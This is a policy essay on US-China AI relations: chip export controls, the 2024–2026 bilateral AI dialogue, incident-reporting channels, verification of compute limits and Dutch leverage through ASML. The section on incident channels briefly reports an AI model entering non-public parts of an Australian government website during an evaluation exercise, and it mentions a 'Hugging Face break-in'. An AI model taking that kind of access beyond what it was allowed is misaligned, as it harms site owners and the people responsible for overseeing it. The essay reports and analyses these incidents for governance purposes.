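BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

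The approvals are a poor measure of how many chips China has received. The same records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

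By then Beijing was restricting the chips at least as much as Washington was. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after the Chinese government began issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside mainland China. That requirement conflicts with the American rule, which is more lenient about an H200 in Shanghai than about one in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

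If all 879,000 approved chips were delivered, all were H200s, and each had 0.4 times the computing power of an Nvidia B300, together they would equal about 350,000 B300s. That is a fifth of the computing power that Huxiu attributes to OpenAI and about seven times what it attributes to DeepSeek.

China's own chip production is much smaller than America's, though estimates of the difference vary widely. In Senate testimony on 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that American companies' designs were produced in about a hundred times the quantity (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Together, these estimates imply a total difference of about 400 times. A projection that Anthropic has cited elsewhere puts Huawei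 at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026, a difference of 25 times. The figures cover different years and different sets of chips, but a sixteenfold disagreement is a reason not to rely on either for fine judgements.

The evidence about what limits Chinese production is better. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory had stopped China's leading chipmakers from producing key components at scale. Huawei had obtained chips illegally from Taiwan for its 910C processor, and the committee considered the later 910D a step backward. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity. SMIC is the country's main advanced chipmaker. The committee favours strict controls, but rationing is hard to explain without a shortage.

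China is also making progress in chipmaking. Researchers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Brussels Report. A prototype is a long way from mass production of good chips, and the investigation does not show when China will get there. Chinese chips can already support serious work, as Meituan showed by training its large model LongCat 2.0 entirely on them.

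Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved hide it. Since 2024, American investigators have been looking at whether foreign companies diverted Nvidia chips to China. The companies under investigation include Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of the chips.

Chinese developers say that computing power limits them. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that chip limits constrain Chinese AI and that Chinese developers need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. The fourfold figure is weaker evidence for chip controls than it seems, because a developer that needs more computing power for the same result has less efficient methods, which it can improve without buying chips. Moonshot's warning about losing its overseas computing is more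 specific and can be tested against the effects of the November rule.

The controls' effect on China's AI capability is less certain than their effect on its computing power. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, but the controls were in force throughout, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. Chhabra asks where the United States would be without the controls, which nobody can answer precisely. China has strong researchers and plenty of electricity, so it would probably have done better with more chips, but distillation and published research could have kept the gap at a few months with or without them.

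### The case for holding chips back

Chhabra calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, but it cannot stop China from expanding its power stations or universities. Chhabra compares the two countries' electricity, talent and computing power and finds China seriously behind only on computing power. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States.

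Nvidia argues that China will build its own chip industry if American companies can't sell to it. Chhabra replies that Beijing will build one anyway. In his view, the Chinese government wants to be independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries dependent on China, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. He expects the same pattern as in 5G mobile networks, where he says Chinese companies filled their technology gaps with foreign help until they could compete globally. Beijing's reluctance to let companies import Nvidia's H200 chips supports him on one point, since access to American chips did not stop China from protecting its own industry. But three years of American restrictions may have made Beijing this cautious.

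Timing is central to Amodei's argument. He thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that the most important period of AI development will probably fall within those years. If so, the controls only have to hold until the United States has built very powerful AI and learned to control it. In January 2026 he compared selling H200 chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

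In his September 2026 essay, Amodei connects the American lead in AI to safety. He hopes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work while the United States keeps its lead. Chip controls make it easier to slow down without losing that lead, but they don't require American companies to do so. A policy consistent with his argument would tie the controls to a domestic requirement for testing or slower training, which none of the American rules from 2022 to 2026 does.

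Export controls also have a military rationale. In a letter opposing the H200 licences, two senior Democrats quoted the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to the Office of Rep. Meeks. This argument does not depend on AGI, but it holds only if the chips reach China's armed forces or civilian models are useful to them.

### The case against

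Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, argues against the controls in a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He traces them to the ideas that governments could make AI safer by restricting computing power and that the United States could exploit "choke points" in supply chains. According to Triolo, the first idea originally concerned misuse by anyone, including terrorists, but around 2021 and 2022 it became a policy aimed at China before officials had thought through the consequences.

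He disputes the military justification because the companies that make China's best models are civilian and, he says, have little or no connection with the armed forces. He also finds it implausible that a Chinese military contractor would send sensitive data to a rented foreign data centre. The first claim is weaker than the second because Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, although a listing is an accusation and does not show how a company uses its chips.

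Triolo estimates the cost of disrupted supply chains at hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it borne by American, Dutch and South Korean companies that would otherwise have spent some of the money on research. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. The burden on other governments has since grown. In the five countries that the November rule added, American-owned companies can still receive chips without a licence if the seller reports the transaction, but a Malaysian or Brazilian company needs one. Officials in these countries could reasonably conclude that the rule protects American cloud companies as well as American security.

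Triolo fears two more serious consequences. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI with the help of Taiwanese chips, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. And safety rules cannot apply everywhere without Chinese participation. He quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

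Events since then support only a moderate version of this claim. Triolo writes that American policy "will continue to preclude" progress on an international safety regime. Yet in September 2026, with the controls still in place, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the next day Trump was talking about joint guardrails. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony,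 according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Controls evidently do not prevent talks, but they could still prevent an agreement that requires much more trust than a dialogue does.

### Asking for restraint while withholding chips

In his September essay, Amodei proposed talks with China and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to stop smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. The state newspaper Global Times then interviewed three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian,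 noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

As Stan points out, the ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as White House policy. But two months later the White House restricted remote access, while Trump still rejected the slowdown. A Chinese official could fairly say that Washington had adopted the containment half of the plan and ignored the rest.

The two requests are logically compatible. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers still agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972. But their arsenals were roughly equal by then, so neither accepted a lasting disadvantage, whereas China would be accepting one. If China's best model is five points behind on some index and both countries' models gain 15 points a year, the lag is four months. If both countries then halve their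 pace, the gap remains five points but the lag grows to eight months. Amodei reassures American readers that pacing would preserve their country's lead, but a Chinese negotiator would object to preserving it.

Beijing's objection also has a weakness, because if uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, China would benefit from slower American progress even if it stayed behind. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly everywhere can consistently oppose chip sales to China, since more chips mean faster development, but the same reasoning applies to chips for OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for withholding chips only from China is about who should lead, and it is unreasonable to expect Chinese officials to accept it as an argument about safety.

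### Chips as something to trade

A supporter of controls can answer that Washington should lift them only as part of an agreement, in return for something it wants, such as inspections. If it lifts them first as a sign of goodwill, China gets the chips and has no further reason to accept limits on training. By this standard, the H200 decision was a poor trade even for people who favour selling. The United States gave up part of its restriction for 25 percent of the revenue, and the published conditions include no safety requirements for the Chinese government.

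Export controls give Washington leverage in a deal only if Beijing believes it would relax them. Chhabra describes China's shortage of chipmaking equipment as leverage, but he also says that the main question is how America can keep China behind "for as long as possible". Someone who holds that view would not want to relax them. The House bill would also make a deal harder, because a president could not promise Blackwell chips that Congress had banned. The two benefits that supporters claim for controls, preserving the American lead and providing leverage, therefore conflict, because each chip Washington trades away reduces its lead.

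An American offer to loosen chip controls becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing has already turned down some American chips that it could have bought. If the US government intends to bargain, it should probably do so while China's chip shortage is severe. China also has leverage through critical minerals, which gives Washington a reason to use its concessions in trade disputes before it gets to AI.

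Timing is also awkward, because a delivered chip works for years, whereas China could abandon a promise to train more slowly at any time. A seller who delivers everything at once therefore takes most of the risk. The US government could release chips in stages as China met its commitments. It could also offer access to chips in data centres outside China, whose owners could cut off access if the agreement broke down. The November rule restricts that kind of access by requiring licences, which the US government could grant as part of a deal.

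## Talks between Washington and Beijing and what could be verified

Washington has not publicly offered China chips in return for safety commitments. The two governments have agreed on little about AI since 2024, and neither gave up anything it valued in those agreements.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. Tarun Chhabra, who now makes Anthropic's case for chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang report in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024), but announced no joint work. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces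 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the day to "setting up the table". The governments later agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, but it did not take place under Biden.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only substantive limit on the use of AI that both governments have accepted. The promise was easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It is also narrow, because an AI system could still interpret radar data and recommend a launch, leaving a president only a few minutes to decide. Neither government can observe from outside how the other's command posts reach a decision.

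At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. No such protocol appears in the published outcomes of the later summits. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* introduced its specialists' comments by referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

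The talks did not take place until September, more than two years after Geneva. Xiao, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents frontier systems were causing.

### The September texts

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. One subject was a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

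The AI talks began as an item on a trade agenda, run by economic officials. This helps because those officials meet often and have things to trade, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. Ng notes that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing has broken off safety talks over unrelated matters before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

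Xi's state visit to Washington followed three days later. Each government published its own account of the results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
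| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. Neither does Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), which reports eight points of consensus and whose headline describes the incident channel using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese word for AI. The two texts probably describe the same thing, since the White House uses "SI" to mean AI in general. If the term were read literally, the channel would cover only incidents involving superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and it would go unused until it was too late to help.

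Neither text defines an incident or specifies who will attend the talks, and these gaps matter more than the choice of name. At a press conference on 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. The spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

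The same summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system caused a military scare, officers might have to use this military link as well as the AI safety channel, and nothing published explains how the two would work together.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

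Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a New York speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

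In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on. No known text therefore sets out the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned the next day.

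There is no clear public evidence that the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November the law professor Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, counted the leaders' hour together as the exchange, or missed their first deadline. Although quiet meetings are normal in diplomacy, one that nobody could confirm would reassure very few people, and the dialogue is supposed to reassure each country about the other.

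### What an incident channel needs

The channel would have to handle incidents like one from June 2026. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, security staff in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company and had to decide whether it was espionage.

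The channel first needs a threshold for which incidents to report. It has to exclude routine software faults, or the recipients would soon stop reading, but it has to cover more than deaths, or this intrusion would go unreported. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. For AI, the only public guidance is Bessent's word "serious". In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

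An AI channel also needs staff, at any hour, who understand the technology and have permission to speak. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres with a permanent watch for this purpose. AI adds a difficulty because a company will usually notice an incident first. California's law on frontier models gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 generally give network operators a few hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. A warning from Washington that took 15 days would arrive too late to help Beijing decide how to respond to an intrusion.

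The message also has to be useful to the Chinese ministry in the example, which would want to know which systems the model had entered, whether it was still running and how to block it. OpenAI, however, would be reluctant to reveal what an unreleased model could do. The ministry might also not believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same apology. The message would be more convincing if it included technical records that the ministry could compare with its own.

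Finally, a telephone link helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a working link. The country sending a warning also needs a duty to act. The 1971 agreement required the country whose weapon was involved to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. The equivalent for AI would be an obligation to shut the model down, which a government can meet only if it has authority over the company.

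Almost no details of the new channel are public. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. The governments have not said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, and Berkowitz found nothing on what the notifications would contain. The governments can reasonably keep names and equipment secret, but keeping the threshold for an incident secret defeats part of the channel's purpose, because developers in both countries need to know what they should report.

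### Scientists, former officials and companies

People outside government have gone into more detail than the governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists since 2023, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. In Venice that September, they called for governments to agree on registering models and reporting incidents, two years before Trump and Xi announced a channel. In their Shanghai statement of July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

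The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 exposed a weakness in the wording. It was plainly the kind of behaviour the scientists had in mind, but whether it crossed the line depends on whether the harm was "serious", the same word that makes Bessent's threshold so vague.

Former officials and business people also meet in Track II talks, where participants do not speak for their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of one series in Beijing in October 2025. The participants discussed semiconductors and other topics off the record, then published the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Bessent gave his November 2026 speech to the National Committee, so officials do pay attention to such groups. It is much harder to show whether a particular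 proposal from such a meeting became government policy.

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their models before release, and be more open about their models' limits. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with two levels of threshold: a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line that a model should never cross.

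These documents contradict the claim that nobody in Chinese AI has thought about extreme risks. They are much weaker evidence about what companies do under commercial pressure, because the signatories judge their own compliance. Companies also judge their own compliance with most American commitments, and can easily withdraw them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its binding promise to pause. Americans would learn more if a Chinese developer let in embedded evaluators, as OpenAI has, than if it signed another commitment.

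### What the two governments could agree on

Proposals for the dialogue range from exchanging telephone numbers to limiting what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo would settle for red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says even Triolo's list is more than the next phase of the dialogue can reasonably deliver.

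Sharing warnings requires the least from governments, which give up only some secrecy and pride. It also needs little verification, because a country that hides an incident gains nothing from the channel, and the other country may mistake the accident for an attack. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy lists this kind of misreading as one of two areas where the two countries' interests overlap.

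The other is biological misuse by individuals and small groups, who could gain abilities that once required a state laboratory. ChinaTechNews reports that Xi proposed at the September summit that the two countries guard together against malicious use of AI. But they would have to do different things to keep dangerous models away from such people. An American company with a closed model can refuse suspicious customers, but a Chinese company that publishes its weights would have to stop publishing the weights of its most dangerous models. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills by only months, so a rule that took years to negotiate would come too late for several generations of models.

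It is unusually easy to verify whether Moonshot has published a model, because the American government can download and test the model without an inspector in Beijing. Theft and private sales would be harder to detect.

Common testing would require more of both governments, because a useful test reveals which dangers its author worries about, and a good biological test contains questions whose answers would help an attacker. Access is also unequal, since American officials can download and examine DeepSeek's models but Chinese officials cannot do the same with Claude. Both governments could get around this by running their tests on the same open-weight model and comparing scores. If the scores agreed, each could test its own unreleased models in the same way and report the results without handing the models over. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests limited exchanges of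 non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even these.

Shared methods do not oblige anyone to act on the results. Abiri argues in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an obstacle to this is the idea, already policy in the United States, that America must sacrifice regulation for speed, which he had attacked in an earlier paper on the AI race.

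Limits on AI training require more of a government than other kinds of agreement. A government that accepts one gives up capability it could have had, and it may lose badly if the other government cheats.

### Checking a limit on training

If the two governments agreed not to allow any model to be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless both consented, inspectors would have to find the chips and the buildings that house them, then establish what the chips had been used for. Yonadav Shavit worked out much of the method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model.

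Because few companies can make advanced AI chips, inspectors could start counting at the factories and compare production records with the owners' declarations. Each chip would have an identity number, and inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask the owners to show them those chips. This would work best for new chips, because many older ones have already passed through resellers and smugglers. China would also have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips, and it has strong reasons to keep them secret from the United States, which is trying to cut off their supplies.

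The count does not have to be perfect, but small errors matter. If China had a million chips like Nvidia's H200 and inspectors missed 1 percent of them, those 10,000 uncounted chips could still complete the forbidden training run in less than a year.

A data centre with 100,000 H200 chips draws more than 100 megawatts, about 70 for the chips and the rest for cooling and other equipment. That is about as much as 80,000 American homes use. Power lines, cooling plant and heat make such a site hard to hide from satellites. A site with 10,000 chips needs a tenth as much electricity and could pass for an ordinary factory. Once inspectors know of a site, they can enter it, count the chips and check how the machines are connected. The connections help them judge whether the site could train a large model, because training requires fast links among thousands of chips, while small separate groups of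 chips can answer customers' questions.

Counting a site's chips does not show how they were used. In a year, 100,000 H200s could complete about 12 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or spend the whole time answering customers' questions, so the owner would have to declare the work. Shavit proposes that the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing, in a form that the owner cannot alter afterwards. The developer also keeps a record of the training data and code. An inspector picks two successive snapshots, repeats the training from the first and checks that it produces the second. Checking 1 percent of the work this way takes only about 1 percent of the original computation.

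Random sampling makes this powerful. If an owner has falsified 5 percent of the declared work and inspectors examine 50 samples chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92 percent.

The formula applies only to chips on the list, so this method cannot detect a hidden data centre, however many samples the inspectors take.

Other weaknesses come from the technology. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers and receiving rewards for the good ones, so much of the computation looks like ordinary service to customers. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every eight months, then in two years a developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that would take 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit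 and negotiate each reduction.

American companies would fear that Chinese inspectors would steal their model weights, and China would distrust monitoring built into American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in its H20 chip. To reduce this distrust, the two governments could build the checking equipment jointly, let each side take apart a random sample of it, and have it report only whether the computing work matches what was declared. Nobody has shown that such a system would survive a determined attack by a major state. It would need years of development, which the governments could begin before they agreed on any limit.

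### How nuclear inspectors managed

Nuclear treaties are the usual model for AI agreements, and they succeeded partly because they set rules that governments could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would accept no more than three. The strategic arms agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. The two superpowers did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

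A similar approach to AI would begin with what is easiest to see, such as very large data centres, and leave smaller training runs for later. AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the materials it requires. A frontier model requires chips from a few factories, just as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium from large and unusual facilities.

AI is harder to monitor and contain than nuclear weapons. Bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in the wrong place is suspicious in itself, but a forbidden training run can use the same chips as a hospital's data centre. A training run also produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves that reveal a nuclear test on the other side of the world. And stolen model weights, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied indefinitely.

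Nuclear agreements have also failed in ways that an AI agreement could repeat. Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, an example of the gap in the sampling formula. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that expelled AI inspectors would already have its chips in place and could start training the same day, so other countries would have much less time to react.

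Arms control is also weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. EconoTimes reported that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen but made no new arms-control agreement.

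### The sceptics and the shared accident

Sceptics have a strong historical case about cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, so the United States gave up its own weapons without being able to confirm that the Soviet Union had done the same. Until checks exist, a promise to limit AI training would invite the same deception. Sceptics can add that a project would be harder to keep secret in the United States than in China, because American employees talk to journalists and sue their employers.

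A government that is behind may also prolong talks to gain time, hoping that its rival slows down meanwhile. Each country can suspect the other of this. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Chinese stalling alone does not explain the delays, since the 28 months between Geneva and New York included a change of American president and a trade war. A sensible precaution is to keep safety measures and existing controls in place throughout, so that neither side gains by dragging out the talks.

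The third objection is that Trump does not want rules. He said so again in Shenzhen, and after the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. But his stated objection there was to global regulation, and an agreement between two governments need not be global. It could also be modest enough not to need a Senate vote. What he would accept is unknown, and his "joint guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a limit on hacking tools.

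The best reply to all three objections is that rivals have repeatedly made agreements when each feared the same accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between them had taken hours to arrive. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from colliding. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, which Moscow at first kept quiet about, governments drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that September. None of these agreements depended on friendly relations, and a country that broke one would mostly have harmed itself.

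Both countries would have little reason to cheat on an agreement to communicate about AI incidents. The same is true of an agreement to share methods for keeping AI under control, which would help each country even if the other learned from it. This argument is weaker for limits on training, because a government that secretly breaks a limit might get ahead. It will comply only if it fears losing control of AI more than it fears its rival.

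Even there, verification can deter cheating without being perfect. The hidden run on 10,000 chips would last between nine and ten months. If satellites, spies and whistle-blowers together had a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month, they would find it before it ended about 88 percent of the time. The 20 percent is invented, but cheating on a small scale does take longer, which gives the other country more time to notice and respond. Verification deters cheating only if discovery brings a response that the cheat wants to avoid, such as the loss of chip supplies.

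The Cold War comparison is least encouraging about speed. The superpowers took 24 years to go from the hotline to inspecting each other's missiles, while Amodei thinks the decisive period of AI development will probably fall within the next several years.

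## What other countries can do

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed AI without the countries that supply chipmaking machines, host data centres or regulate the markets where the models are sold. The two-country view is roughly right about who builds frontier AI, but it treats these other countries as bystanders. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that countries without frontier systems matter greatly to how advanced AI will affect people's lives. Influencing the developers themselves is harder. To do that, a government needs something that Washington or Beijing wants, and must be able to withhold it without suffering more than the US or China would.

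### Dutch lithography machines

The Netherlands seems to have the most leverage of any middle power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and produces about 70 a year. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses interviews with former American and Dutch officials to examine how much this leverage helped the Dutch when the US government wanted ASML to sell less to China.

The dispute was over ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips. In January 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict the most advanced of them, and that June it introduced a licence requirement. But it then licensed further shipments, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch-made DUV machines. The Netherlands adopted matching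 rules in September 2024, which put Dutch officials back in charge of the licences.

The Dutch had apparently won time, but most of the former American officials said they had waited to keep their allies' goodwill, and none said they had feared Dutch retaliation. Several regretted not pushing harder. The United States could have imposed its rules from the start, because EUV machines use a light source built in San Diego and chips designed with American software. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, it would hurt American companies but also ruin ASML's business, and Washington could retaliate through finance or defence. Few countries control anything as difficult to replace, so the case is a strong test of whether controlling a supply gives a country leverage.

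American restraint has since weakened. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in protest, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Congress nevertheless added the bill to its annual defence package on 8 December. The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington the next day to lobby against it (Stan, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, 2026).

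The bill could cost ASML a lot of business. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's share of the company's 2025 revenue at 27 percent. A Dutch member of parliament quoted in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) put it at 33 percent and said ASML expected about 20 percent in 2026.

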